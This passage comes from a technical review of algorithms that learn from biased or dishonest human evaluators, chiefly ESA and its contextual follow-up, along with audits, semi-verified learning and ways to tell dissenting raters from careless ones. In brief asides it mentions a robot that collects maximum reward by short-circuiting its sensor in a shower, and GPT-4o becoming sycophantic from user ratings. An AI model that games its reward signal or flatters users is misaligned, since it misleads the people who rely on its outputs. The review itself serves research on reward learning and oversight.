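| 20% | Low regret | Low regret |
| 40% | Sometimes picks a worse option | Regret close to zero |
| 60% | Linear regret | Low regret |
| 80% | Linear regret | Low regret |
| 100% | Fails | Fails |

Dawid–Skene is therefore slightly better if all the evaluators are truthful. Ghasemi and Crowley attribute ESA's extra regret to axiom checking. Noise in the audits probably also contributes, because it gives equally honest evaluators unequal weights, and averaging with unequal weights cancels less noise than averaging with equal ones.

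The results for a 40% share show that biased evaluators can shift the combined score even when they are outnumbered, if their errors are large enough.

When every evaluator is biased, no weighting can recover the truth. According to the paper, ESA then reduces every weight to zero and chooses at random, which would be safer than following the false scores. But the published algorithm can't reduce every weight to zero, because step 5 makes the weights add up to 1 however badly the evaluators have done.

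**Noise and update rate.** In further bandit runs with noise added to the axiom signal, ESA's performance worsened steadily as the noise increased, but even at the highest level, σ = 2, its regret grew more slowly than the number of steps. Lowering the update rate η from 0.5 to 0.1 slowed learning, and raising it to 2 brought little improvement.

In another version, the biased evaluators could change the size of their bias to keep as much weight as possible. They reduced it almost to zero, as the 2σ theorem would suggest. Ghasemi and Crowley also simulated bias spreading through a network in which a few evaluators have very many connections. They made one evaluator biased and let the bias pass to neighbours with some probability. ESA moved weight away from evaluators as they became biased and towards the few who remained truthful. It doesn't need evaluators' errors to be independent, because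 it compares each evaluator with the axiom.

An agent could also imitate the majority's behaviour instead of learning from scores. In one comparison, a simplified version of a well-known imitation method earned a latent reward of 0.94, against 2.13 for ESA. The imitator did badly because it copied the majority's bias too. The paper does not name the testbed for this comparison.

Ghasemi and Crowley see the need for fixed, hand-written axioms as the method's main limitation, and propose automating the search for axioms as the next step.

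### Evaluators who are honest only on some subjects

ESA gives each evaluator the same weight on every subject, even one who is accurate on mathematics but flatters people about politics.

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, address this problem in a follow-up from March. They call such people "Jekyll & Hyde" evaluators. Their new algorithm, CESA-LinUCB, describes each situation by a list of numbers x and estimates the probability that evaluator m is reliable in it:

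$$\hat{w}_m(x) = \sigma(\theta_m \cdot x)$$

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and θ_m is a list of numbers that the algorithm learns for each evaluator. Each audit now provides a training example. If evaluator m's score matches the audit result, the algorithm adjusts θ_m to raise m's predicted reliability in similar situations. If it doesn't match, the algorithm lowers that prediction. The agent then estimates the value of each action from all the scores, weighting each score by its evaluator's predicted reliability.

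If the agent trusts an evaluator who is biased in some situation, its estimates stay wrong however much data it collects. If it distrusts an honest evaluator, it loses useful data and learns more slowly, but the remaining data still lead to the right answer. Ghasemi and Crowley prove this as a lemma, which suggests that the algorithm should distrust an evaluator when in doubt.

They also derive a limit on the latent regret after T steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

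$$\sqrt{T\,d_{VC}} + d\,\sqrt{T}$$

where d is the length of the list x and d_VC measures how complicated the boundary is between the situations in which an evaluator is honest and those in which the evaluator is not. Someone who lies about one broad subject is easy to learn. Someone who lies in many scattered situations requires more audits.

The simulation had ten evaluators, five possible actions and situations each described by 20 numbers. Two evaluators were always honest. Three were honest in half of all situations and reversed their scores in the other half. The remaining five gave every action a score of about 1.

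The paper describes this as an 80% hostile majority, which makes the test sound harder than it is. Five of the evaluators give every action the same score, so they don't affect which action has the highest average. The average goes wrong only where the three evaluators who sometimes lie are lying, because they outnumber the two honest ones.

CESA-LinUCB's regret levelled off at about 100. Learning from the median score instead led to regret above 1,900, worse than learning from the plain average. When Ghasemi and Crowley built the same trust model into Thompson sampling, a different bandit algorithm, regret was about 750. The two honest evaluators received 60–80% of the total weight. The evaluators who lied on only some subjects received about as little as those who praised everything, so the results don't clearly show that the algorithm used their feedback on the subjects where they were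 honest.

The most practical result is that auditing about 5% of steps worked almost as well as auditing every step. Performance improved sharply up to that point, and with audits on fewer than 1% of steps, the algorithm often failed to learn which evaluators to trust. However, each audit established whether the agent's action was actually good, and a safety rule about lava can do this only for actions involving lava.

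## What the case for sparse axioms assumes

According to Ghasemi and Crowley, a few checkable rules are enough to recover the latent reward even when most evaluators are biased. Their argument for ESA needs four premises:

1. Evaluators who would mislead the agent anywhere also give wrong scores where an axiom applies.
2. Where an axiom applies, the value it assigns is correct, at least on average.
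3. Any bias large enough to change what the agent does costs an evaluator more in audits than honesty would.
4. Some evaluators are truthful, including about everything that no axiom covers.

If all four premises are true, the weight moves to the truthful evaluators and the trusted reward approaches R* everywhere. This follows from the premises by simple algebra, so the case for ESA depends on whether they are true.

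### Coverage

In the grid experiment, eight of the ten evaluators lie about both the lava and the candy. Suppose instead that these eight report lava truthfully, at −50, and lie only about the candy square, giving it +10 instead of −0.1. All ten evaluators then have a loss of 0 in an audit on lava, so every weight stays at 0.1. The trusted reward for candy is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = 7.98, the same as the plain average. The agent avoids the lava and goes for the candy, however many audits it carries out.

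This does not contradict Proposition 2, because informational dominance fails here. Biased and truthful evaluators have the same expected loss, so there is no positive margin γ. But a developer can't check informational dominance without knowing which evaluators are biased, which is what the audits were supposed to reveal.

Evaluators can pass in this way without trying to deceive anyone. The users whose ratings probably helped make GPT-4o sycophantic would presumably have rejected an answer that told them to mix bleach with ammonia, but a rule about dangerous chemicals doesn't test whether they favor flattery.

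The paper also leaves unclear what an audit does away from the lava. The published algorithm looks up an axiom value for whichever step it audits, but the paper gives a value only for lava. If every other square had a value of 0, audits would catch the candy lie, but an honest evaluator who gave the goal its true +20 would have a loss of 20. An evaluator who gave −50 to lava and 0 to everything else would have zero loss and would tell the agent nothing about where to go. If the axiom instead returned the true value of every square, it would be the same as R*.

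The best defence of the premise is that some faults affect all of a person's work. An evaluator who clicks without reading will make mistakes about lava as well as candy, so a mistake about one is good evidence that their feedback on the other is unreliable. This is plausible for inattention, but much less so for a mistaken belief about one subject. Gold questions depend on a similar assumption, that an evaluator's scores on checkable items predict their accuracy on the rest.

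Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a household robot that gets the maximum reward for standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. The robot can't tell whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes. For every possible true reward, an opposite one could have produced the same observations under a different pattern of corruption, and an agent that does well under one does badly under the other. Everitt and colleagues prove that, without any limits on the corruption, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

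Their positive results assume that the designers have made the reward correct in certain "safe" states, and that at most a fixed number of the other states are corrupt. Axioms can play the role of the safe states. ESA sets no limit on corruption elsewhere, and relies instead on a link between people's errors on the axioms and their errors elsewhere.

### Auditing the disputed cases

A developer could instead audit the subjects on which evaluators might be biased. Ghasemi and Crowley argue in the revised version of their follow-up paper that such audits are necessary. They claim that, without audits, any algorithm can lose at least a quarter of the gap between the best action and the alternative on every step where most evaluators are biased.

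The printed proof contains a slip. Its biased evaluators give the same scores in both worlds it compares, but they disagree with the honest evaluators in one world and agree with them in the other, so the agent could tell the worlds apart. The claim still holds in a simpler example. Suppose 20 of 100 evaluators always prefer action A, 20 always prefer B, and 60 choose at random. The labels are the same whether A's supporters or B's are the honest ones.

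The audits must therefore include disputed situations. If these make up 1% of all situations and the agent audits 5% of its steps, it audits a disputed one about once in 2,000 steps. In the grid, very few such audits would be enough. With η = 0.5, one audit of the candy square would reduce the eight evaluators' combined weight from 80% to 2.5%, and a second would reduce it almost to zero.

But somebody has to know that the candy is worth −0.1, and no safety rule provides that value. The audits in the follow-up require this kind of knowledge, and Ghasemi and Crowley assume that an audit correctly reveals whether an evaluator is reliable in that situation more often than chance. Auditing addresses the coverage problem much better than a rule about lava, but it replaces axioms with something closer to expert judgement, which costs more. Their new limit on regret includes the term √(T·d_VC/p_aud),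 where p_aud is the share of steps audited, so cutting the audit rate to a quarter of its value doubles that term.

### Trusted ratings of random items

An older paper, *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016), shows how to choose what to check when nobody knows which ratings are dishonest. In its setting, a manager wants to find the best items in a large collection, but only a fraction α of the raters are reliable. The others can collude and may know exactly how the reliable ones behave.

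Reliable raters roughly agree about which items are best, so they form one large cluster. If they make up 20% of all raters (α = 20%), at most five separate clusters can be that large. The manager rates a few randomly chosen items and picks the cluster that best matches those ratings. The manager's ratings are necessary because dishonest raters could copy the reliable raters' pattern with the items shuffled, and the raters' data alone would not show which group was reliable.

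Finding the clusters is difficult because two raters will almost never have rated the same items. The algorithm estimates a full table of which items each rater would put in the top group, fitting it to the observed ratings while keeping the number of independent patterns among the rows small. It also limits how many items each row can select, which stops a spammer from gaining influence by praising half the collection. The manager rates items only after everyone else has finished, so dishonest raters can't adapt to the manager's ratings.

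Let β be the share of items the manager wants to keep, and let ε be how far their average quality may fall below that of the best possible selection, on a scale from 0 to 1. When there are as many items as raters, the number of ratings required from each rater, k, and from the manager, k₀, are of the order of

$$k \sim \frac{1}{\beta\,\alpha^3\,\epsilon^4}, \qquad k_0 \sim \frac{\log\big(1/(\alpha\beta\epsilon)\big)}{\beta\,\epsilon^2}$$

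Neither number grows with the size of the collection. But for α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the formulas give about 12.5 million ratings per rater and 6,200 by the manager. Steinhardt and colleagues say the requirement for raters is probably higher than necessary, while the manager's is close to the minimum. Their theorem therefore shows that recovery from a dishonest majority is possible, but doesn't provide a practical method.

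The reliable raters may be stricter or more lenient than the manager. They only have to agree, on average, that one item is better than another when the manager thinks it is much better. The guarantee weakens as this agreement weakens. If ratings are either good or bad and each reliable rating matches the manager's 60% of the time, the permitted shortfall rises from ε to 6ε.

Random selection answers the coverage objection when lies are common. If a group lies about 10% of items, 50 random checks have only a 0.5% chance of missing every lie. If it lies about one item in 1,000, the same number of checks has a 95% chance of missing every lie. The theorem doesn't rule out such rare lies, because it guarantees only average quality. One terrible item among 1,000 selected items lowers the average by at most 0.001. In the grid, the candy is one square out of 100, so checking 20 random squares would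 miss it 80% of the time.

*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) found the same limit in a related setting, where reviewers judge whether items are good or bad. If each honest reviewer judges ten random items without error, a fixed number of verified answers is enough to recover nearly all the right answers, even if only slightly more than one reviewer in 1,024 is honest. This requires an astronomical number of reviewers, more than n¹⁰ for n items. Recovering every answer can take far more verification. If the reviews establish that at most one of 1,000 items is bad, but not which one, finding it requires verifying a large share of the items.

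Unlike random sampling, safety rules can cover events too rare to appear in a sample, but only if someone has thought of the danger in advance. A developer could therefore reasonably use both methods, though they would miss a rare lie on a subject that no rule covers.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, call this general approach *semi-verified learning*. An algorithm first reduces the untrusted data to a short list of possible answers, then uses trusted examples to choose between them. The number of trusted examples needed grows only logarithmically with the length of the list. But the definition requires these examples to come from the distribution the learner wants to learn about, and a rule that applies only to lava doesn't meet this requirement. Accuracy also depends on the list. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025),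 earlier algorithms produced only rough candidates, so using trusted examples to choose the best one still left large errors.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compared random checks alone with random checks combined with several known schemes of *peer prediction*, which pay evaluators according to how their reports relate to other people's. Under fairly natural conditions, random checks alone needed no more access to the truth than the combined schemes.

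ESA also chooses which steps to audit at random, after the scores have arrived, so evaluators can't be careful only on the audited steps. But an evaluator who knows that the only axiom concerns lava also knows that scores for candy won't be audited.

### Accuracy

The theorem about adversaries who tell smaller lies assumes that the axiom signal's errors average to zero. A narrow rule can't give an unbiased estimate of everything people want from the agent, except perhaps in the few cases where the rule alone determines what they want.

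If a rule is wrong, ESA reduces the weight of honest evaluators as quickly as a correct rule would reduce the weight of dishonest ones. Suppose a rule gives a value of 0 to any answer that states a medicine's dose. A user asks about an emergency, and an answer with the correct dose has a true value of 1. Eight truthful evaluators score the answer 1 and have a loss of 1. Two others always repeat the rule's value and have no loss. After ten such audits with η = 0.5, the truthful majority's combined weight falls from 80% to 2.6% on every subject.

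ESA tolerates noise in the axiom signal, but this doesn't help if a rule is wrong in the same direction each time, because more audits then make the damage worse.

Even a sound rule may not supply the number that ESA needs. "Never enter lava" implies that lava is bad, but not that its value is −50. An honest evaluator who scores it at −30 would have a loss of 20. The settings for the grid experiment list a simpler test, which counts any score above −5 for lava as a lie. The developer then only needs to know that lava is clearly bad. A similar test would suit preference labels, where an evaluator either chooses the answer that breaks the rule or doesn't. But the published algorithm and the theorem both use the distance between the score and the axiom signal.

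### Small lies

Even when an axiom is unbiased, an evaluator can sometimes tell harmful lies without raising their average loss. Suppose the axiom signal is always off by 0.5 and is as likely to be too high as too low. A truthful evaluator has a loss of 0.5 in every audit. An evaluator who always adds 0.5 to the true value has a loss of 0 in half the audits and 1 in the other half, which also averages 0.5.

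Suppose the agent must choose between an action worth 1.0 and one worth 0.7, and evaluators with 80% of the weight add 0.5 to their scores for the worse one. The worse action's trusted reward is then 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.1, so the agent prefers it. The weights will vary by chance during the audits, but nothing consistently shifts them towards the truthful evaluators.

The theorem allows this because it rules out only biases above 2σ, which is 1 here (the average error σ is 0.5). But it contradicts the conclusion Ghasemi and Crowley draw from the theorem, that adversaries who stay within this limit are no longer effectively adversarial. They account for this harm in their follow-up, where evaluators count as reliable if their bias is below some tolerance. The bound on regret there includes that tolerance multiplied by the number of steps, so the harm from tolerated bias can grow for as long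 as the agent runs.

This example uses an unusual kind of error. If the axiom's errors followed a normal distribution with the same average size, the liars' average loss would be about 0.65 instead of 0.5. With η = 0.5, about 13 audits of the worse action would then bring the liars' weight below 60%, and the agent would prefer the better action. Using the squared distance as the loss would also help. In the original example, the average squared loss is 0.25 for honesty and 0.5 for the lie, so eight audits would be enough.

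Squared distance has its own weakness, because it doesn't distinguish noise from bias. Suppose a truthful evaluator's scores vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.5, while a biased evaluator always adds 0.5. Both have the same average squared loss, but only the noise would cancel out over many evaluators. A developer can tell the two apart by keeping the sign of each error, because over many audits the truthful evaluator's errors average out to zero and the biased evaluator's to +0.5.

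The theorem assumes that truthful evaluators report R* exactly, so noise in their scores also weakens its guarantee. In the earlier example, an axiom signal that was off by 2 on average limited an adversary's bias to 4. If truthful evaluators are also off by 2 on average, and both kinds of error are normal and independent, their expected loss rises from 2 to 2.8. An adversary without noise could then have a bias of up to 4.8 before the theorem guaranteed it a higher loss than truthful evaluators.

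### When nobody is truthful

ESA can only reweight the evaluators it has. If all ten give the same false scores, every audit multiplies their weights by the same number, and dividing by the sum restores each weight to 0.1. The trusted reward for candy is then 10, and the agent goes to the candy. If the evaluators differ, the weight moves to whichever one errs least in audits, however biased that evaluator is elsewhere.

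Ghasemi and Crowley report a random fallback for this case, but it doesn't follow from the published algorithm. Either the code for the experiment differs from that algorithm or the explanation of the result is wrong.

A real fail-safe would be easy to add. Dividing by the sum hides how badly the evaluators did, so the developer should also record the losses themselves. If even the best evaluator has an average loss of 49 on lava, the developer can stop training and find other evaluators.

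### What the experiments tested

The grid experiment could not test the coverage premise, because its design guaranteed that it was true. A useful experiment would vary how often the people who lie about candy also lie about lava, and measure how strong that link must be for ESA to work.

The settings for the hopping robot list the latent reward as the audit signal, rather than a rule about progress. At an audit rate of 10% over 50,000 steps, the agent would have looked up the true reward about 5,000 times.

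The narrower rule might not have worked. Suppose it gave 1 for progress and 0 for none. When the robot hops at a speed of 2, the truthful score of 3 has a loss of 2 and the lazy evaluators' score of −2 has a loss of 3, so the truthful evaluators gain weight. But when the robot strains without moving, the truthful score is about 1, for staying upright, and the lazy evaluators' score is 0. The lazy score matches the rule exactly, so the truthful evaluators lose weight. An untrained robot may well spend a lot of time straining without moving.

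The experiments also lack an important comparison with an agent that learns only from the audits. In the bandit problem, audits on 10% of 5,000 steps give about 500 readings of the axiom signal, or about 50 for each of the ten options if the agent divides them evenly. If each is a noisy reading of an option's true value, as the theorem assumes, the agent could estimate each value to within about 0.3, even at the highest noise level tested (σ = 2). Unless the best options were very close in value, it would hardly need the evaluators.

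Evaluators are needed when the audits are too narrow to show what to do, as in the grid. Sparse axioms were designed for this case, which is also where the coverage problem is most serious.

### Who writes the axioms

Physical constants and logical facts hold whatever the evaluators think, but a safety constraint depends on somebody's decision about what counts as too dangerous. Most people would accept a rule against mixing bleach with ammonia, but many doctors would object to a rule against stating drug doses.

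A developer who put the rule about doses directly into training would affect only answers about medicine. In ESA, the same rule gives the developer more power, because it also reduces the influence that people who disagree with it have on answers about every other subject, including tax, poetry and politics.

In theoretical work on trusted data, the people who supply that data define what counts as correct. In Steinhardt and colleagues' theorem, an item's true quality is the rating the manager would give it on average. Meister and Valiant present this as an advantage. They imagine a company that has a large set of customer reviews but no record of which customers are students. If the company hires a few students to rate some random products, it can recover what students as a group think of nearly all the products, provided that enough students contributed to the original reviews. Hiring pensioners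 instead would recover pensioners' preferences from the same reviews.

Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, argues that the rules by which AI systems assign credibility should be explicit and open to challenge. His main example is an unwritten bias he found in leading language models, which penalise an argument when its content conflicts with the ideological position expected of its source. People can read written axioms and object to them, but in practice a developer would have to publish the axioms and record which ones lowered each evaluator's weight. Limiting a rule's effect to labels on related subjects would also reduce the damage if the rule were wrong.

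Ghasemi and Crowley propose an automated search for axioms, which would need evidence about which rules are correct. If that evidence came from the same evaluators, the axioms could inherit the majority's bias, and audits would then favour the people who share it.

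## Telling an unreliable evaluator from a dissenting one

An evaluator who fails an audit or disagrees with most colleagues may be careless, or may have read everything and want the model to behave differently. A developer has good reason to exclude a careless evaluator but not necessarily a dissenting one, but most screening methods give both a low score.

### Error, ambiguity and disagreement

An *error* is a label that the evaluator would change after reading carefully and learning the relevant facts, such as a preference for an answer that names the wrong president. An item is *ambiguous* when a careful evaluator could choose either answer, and might choose differently next week. For example, a user writes "Tell me about Mercury", and one answer describes the planet while the other describes the metal. *Sincere disagreement* occurs when careful, informed evaluators understand the item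 in the same way and still want different answers. For example, when a user asks about a failing relationship, some evaluators want the model to be blunt and others want it to be gentle, and they would still disagree after a second reading.

An agreement score is the share of items on which an evaluator matches the others. Every mismatch lowers it by the same amount, whatever the cause.

Suppose 70% of items are ordinary, and careful evaluators side with the majority on 95% of those. The other 30% are contested, and a careful dissenter sides with the minority on all of them. A second evaluator shares the majority's views but guesses on half of all items.

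| Evaluator | Agreement on ordinary items | Agreement on contested items | Agreement on all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful dissenter | 95% | 0% | 66.5% |
| Guesses on half of all items | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |

The dissenter's total agreement is 0.7 × 95% = 66.5%, and the guesser's is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%. A cutoff of 70% therefore removes the dissenter, who read everything, and keeps the guesser, who read half. No cutoff can keep the dissenter and remove the guesser, because the guesser scores higher. Correcting for chance agreement with kappa or alpha doesn't change their order, and neither will a consensus method whenever its estimated right answers follow the majority.

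Giving each evaluator a separate trust weight for each subject can make this worse, because the dissenter's weight on the contested subject then reflects 0% agreement. A method that allows negative weights, like that of Hosseini and colleagues, will then reverse the dissenter's labels. Their method has no category for sincere dissent, so it treats the dissenter as adversarial.

### Asking again

Asking the same questions twice distinguishes these two evaluators well. If careful people change their minds on only 1% of items, the dissenter repeats 99% of choices. The guesser repeats at most about 75%, and only 62% if they are inattentive on different items the second time. With 20 repeated items and a pass mark of 19, the dissenter would fail about 2% of the time, and the guesser would pass about 2% of the time.

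Having evaluators judge an item twice can also show why it splits 100 of them 73 to 27, as in the example about the South African president. About 61% will repeat their choice if they all share the same mild preference, 100% if they form two fixed camps, and 73% if 46 always choose the majority answer and the other 54 click at random.

These figures are cleaner than real data would be. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices after three days, and a dissenter with weak views would also be inconsistent. Repeating the questions also can't distinguish dissent from a habit such as always picking the longer answer.

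Ordinary items help distinguish a dissenting evaluator from an unreliable one. The dissenter agrees with the majority on 95% of them, while someone who always picks the longer answer will be wrong whenever the shorter one is clearly better. An evaluator who is highly consistent, usually agrees with the majority on ordinary items and often disagrees on contested ones probably has a real difference of opinion.

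But the developer first has to know which items are contested. Suppose a fifth of evaluators hold the minority view. With three labels per item, all three will match on 52% of the contested items, so those items will look uncontested. About 14% of the uncontested items will look contested because an evaluator made a mistake. With ten labels per item, only 11% of contested items would look unanimous, but few developers pay for ten.

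Another way is to ask evaluators for their reasons. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) describes work by Weber-Genzel and colleagues (2024), who collect annotators' explanations and evaluate them to find errors. This is slower, and their method covers only one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### One right answer per group

NUTMEG itself uses information about who the annotators are. Earlier models, such as MACE (2013), assume that each item has one right label and that any other label is a mistake. Ivey and colleagues assume one right label per item for each group of annotators. Annotator j, from group k, gives the group's label T_ik on item i with probability θ_j, and otherwise "spams", choosing from a personal distribution ξ_j that ignores the item:

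$$P(A_{ij}=a) = \theta_j\,\mathbb{1}(a = T_{ik}) + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(a)$$

The method estimates the groups' labels and the competences θ_j together, much as Dawid and Skene's does.

Annotators with θ = 0.8 spam 20% of the time. When they spam, they choose evenly between two labels, so they give their group's label 90% of the time. If five such annotators from one group split three for A and two for B, the odds that A is right are 9 to 1, so the two B labels are probably mistakes. If the two who chose B are instead the only members of a second group, the odds that B is that group's label are 81 to 1, and their labels count as evidence of competence.

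To test this, Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, giving each of 500 items five labels. They varied how often the two groups held opposite views and how often annotators spammed. NUTMEG's competence estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE's. NUTMEG also recovered the minority's views much better than the older methods when the groups often disagreed, and it recovered the majority's views nearly as well as they did.

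The labels of small groups are harder to recover. In a second simulation, the groups disagreed on 20% of items and annotators spammed 10% of the time. With a minority of 30% and five labels per item, NUTMEG recovered 92% of the minority's labels. Giving the minority the majority's true labels would already be right on 80%, so the gain is only 12 percentage points. With a minority of 10%, NUTMEG would have needed more than 15 labels per item to do as well. Most of the difficulty is that often nobody from the group labels the item. If a group makes up 10% of annotators, five random labels include none from its members 59% of the time, compared with 17% for a group of 30%.

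The experimenters then trained classifiers on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouping annotators by gender, age, race or education. On politeness, the classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels came closest to the ratings of new annotators from each group. On offensiveness, no method was significantly better than another. The experimenters' explanation is that opinions about offensiveness varied from person to person and not by group.

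This model still classifies dissenters as spammers if their views don't follow from any recorded characteristic. Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could instead group people by how they label, which would also avoid collecting personal data, but they did not test this approach.

### Finding groups from the labels

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) looks for groups of evaluators using only their labels. The idea is that dissenters agree with each other more often than guessers agree with anyone. In the worked case, two dissenters match on about 93% of items because they make the same choice on every contested one. Two people who each guess on half of all items match on only 60%.

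Crowd-PrefRL codes each label as +1 or −1 and computes the covariance between each pair of users' labels. It then gives each user i a weight v_i, chosen so that the products of pairs of weights match these covariances as closely as possible. These weights form the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix. The crowd's label for a comparison x is the sign of the weighted sum Σ v_i f_i(x), where f_i(x) is user i's label. Users who mostly oppose the majority get negative weights.

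Chhan and colleagues tested this on a simulated hopping robot with 150 simulated users. Of these, 110 preferred whichever clip showed more forward speed, and 40 preferred whichever showed higher jumps. After 25,000 training steps, the weights formed two clusters, and a standard statistical criterion also indicated that two was the right number of groups. Combining the labels within each cluster gave the wrong preference about 1% of the time for the minority and never for the majority.

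After 100,000 steps the clusters had disappeared. The robot had learned to run and jump at the same time, so the clip where it ran faster usually also showed the higher jump, and the two groups chose the same clips for different reasons. A developer can find dissenters only in comparisons that force a choice between what the groups want.

The robot test was also easier than the worked case. Early in training, clips in which the robot moved faster tended to show slightly lower jumps, so the groups disagreed often enough for the minority's weights to turn negative. The dissenter in the worked case agrees with the majority on two-thirds of items, so a method that assigns one weight per person could easily give the dissenter and the guesser similar weights. To tell them apart, a developer would have to compare people pair by pair or restrict the analysis to contested subjects.

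Crowd-PrefRL needs every user to label every comparison, so with 150 users, each comparison needs 150 labels. The clusters also don't reveal users' motives. Parisi and colleagues, who developed the weighting method in 2014, showed that it could identify a "cartel", a small group trying to steer the result away from the truth. Chhan and colleagues redefine a cartel as any minority with consistently different feedback. The same calculation finds both kinds of group, because 40 users who want higher jumps and 40 who pretend to want them give identical labels.

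### Keeping the individual labels

None of these analyses is possible if a dataset stores only the majority's verdict. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) therefore includes each rater's safety judgements, along with the rater's gender, age group and ethnicity. In one part, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which a person had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply.

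Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work. They looked for signs of carelessness, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same rating, rather than disagreement with other raters. This protects most dissenters, though a rater who sincerely found nothing unsafe in any conversation could still fail the second check. The researchers acknowledge that distinguishing sincere beliefs from noise needs more work.

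In-house safety experts, who also write the guidelines for raters, labelled the same conversations. They disagreed with the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of them, calling 30% unsafe that the crowd called safe and 4% safe that the crowd called unsafe. The crowd's majority verdict would therefore score 66% on a test marked by the experts and fail a 70% cutoff. The experts may have recognised dangers that ordinary people missed, or company policy may be stricter than public opinion, and the percentages are consistent with both explanations.

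Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, trains a model on every pairing of annotator and item so that it can predict how particular people would judge an item. A developer still has to decide whose predicted judgements count.

### What three psychiatrists disagreed about

Jafari and colleagues tested whether expertise settles contested questions by having three psychiatrists rate 360 answers to invented messages from people in distress. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the answers, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written which. Afterwards, each psychiatrist gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes.

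The table shows agreement on each criterion, measured by the intraclass correlation, where below 0.40 counts as poor. It also shows each psychiatrist's average rating, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| Criterion | Agreement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity about the model's limits | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm (5 = none) | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm (5 = none) | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
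| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Disagreement also varied with the danger involved. The average distance between a rating and the three psychiatrists' mean was 0.60 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The 0.14-point difference in disagreement between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small.

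Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to three clinical philosophies that emerged in the interviews. Psychiatrist A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and passed most answers that couldn't. Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold answer would make the person close the chat and never ask for help again. Psychiatrist C cared most about the person's culture and circumstances. Because a chatbot can't know these, C wanted it to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. B remarked that "there's no blood test for a good response," and the researchers argue that more discussion would not have resolved the disagreement, because agreement would have required someone to abandon a defensible way of practising.

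The evidence for this explanation is good on one criterion and weak on most others. C gave 92% of answers the same low mark for clarity about limits and could say exactly why, so C seems to have applied a stable standard. The harm ratings fit the explanation less well. Jafari and colleagues write that C saw the most potential for harm, and they present this as part of a coherent outlook. But a 5 on their scale means no foreseeable harm, so C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 mean that C saw the least. B gave the harshest harm ratings, even though A was the one whose first concern was safety. Either the evaluators' philosophies predict the ratings less well than the paper suggests, or somebody made the common mistake of reading the scale backwards.

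Each psychiatrist also rated each answer only once, so we don't know how often they would have agreed with themselves. And if nearly all the answers were fairly harmless, the lack of real variation between them would lower the intraclass correlation even if the psychiatrists' ratings were close.

Even the disagreement about limits may come partly from how A and C read the instructions. The rubric gave a 4 for a "clear role statement" and a recommendation of professional care where needed. C's demand for an explicit statement seems closer to this wording than A's more lenient reading. A sentence specifying whether the model must say that it is an AI would probably have brought their marks closer together, though it would not have settled whether a chatbot *should* say this to every distressed person. Whoever writes the rubric has to decide that.

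### One standard or many

Some disagreement in any pool of evaluators will be sincere. A developer has to decide what to do with it, and can't make that decision using statistics. Liu and colleagues describe it as a choice of what to estimate: an average preference, a separate one for each group or person, or some compromise that protects against bad outcomes.

One argument for a single standard is that a user gets only one answer. If half the evaluators want the model to refuse a request and half want it to comply, training on both sets of labels produces unpredictable behaviour. A written standard at least lets outsiders see what the developer wanted and object to it. Jafari and colleagues object that averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings gives a result that matches nobody's clinical judgement. They recommend keeping the disagreement, but their objection equally supports picking one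 coherent approach and following it.

The opposing objection is that excluding evaluators decides whose values count, without making that choice visible. The exclusion can also affect subjects far from the one in dispute. Suppose a cutoff removes 20 of 100 evaluators because they dissent on religion. The original 100 favoured blunt medical answers by 55 to 45, and all 20 were among the 55. The remaining evaluators oppose bluntness by 45 to 35, although nobody decided that the model should be gentler about medicine.

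Keeping dissenting evaluators doesn't guarantee them any influence. If 80 of 100 evaluators prefer one answer, the Bradley–Terry formula fits a score gap of 1.39, and training with τ = 0.2 multiplies that answer's odds by about 1,000. The other 20 evaluators' labels are in the dataset, but the model will almost never give the answer they preferred. Representing them requires a fair entrance test and either a separate reward for their group or a rule that gives minorities some weight.

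Whether to hold evaluators to a single standard depends on the question. The case for one is much stronger on matters of fact, because an evaluator who sincerely names the wrong president is still wrong. But that standard has to come from checking the facts rather than taking a vote, since most of a group can be wrong about a persuasive answer.

A single standard is also better for safety limits when the danger is clear and falls on people who had no say. An evaluator who sees nothing wrong with instructions for making a poison shouldn't shift the model towards providing them. To prevent this, the developer only needs to overrule the label, not exclude the evaluator. In DICES, for example, a developer could adopt the experts' verdicts on all 350 conversations without concluding that the crowd is unreliable about everything else.

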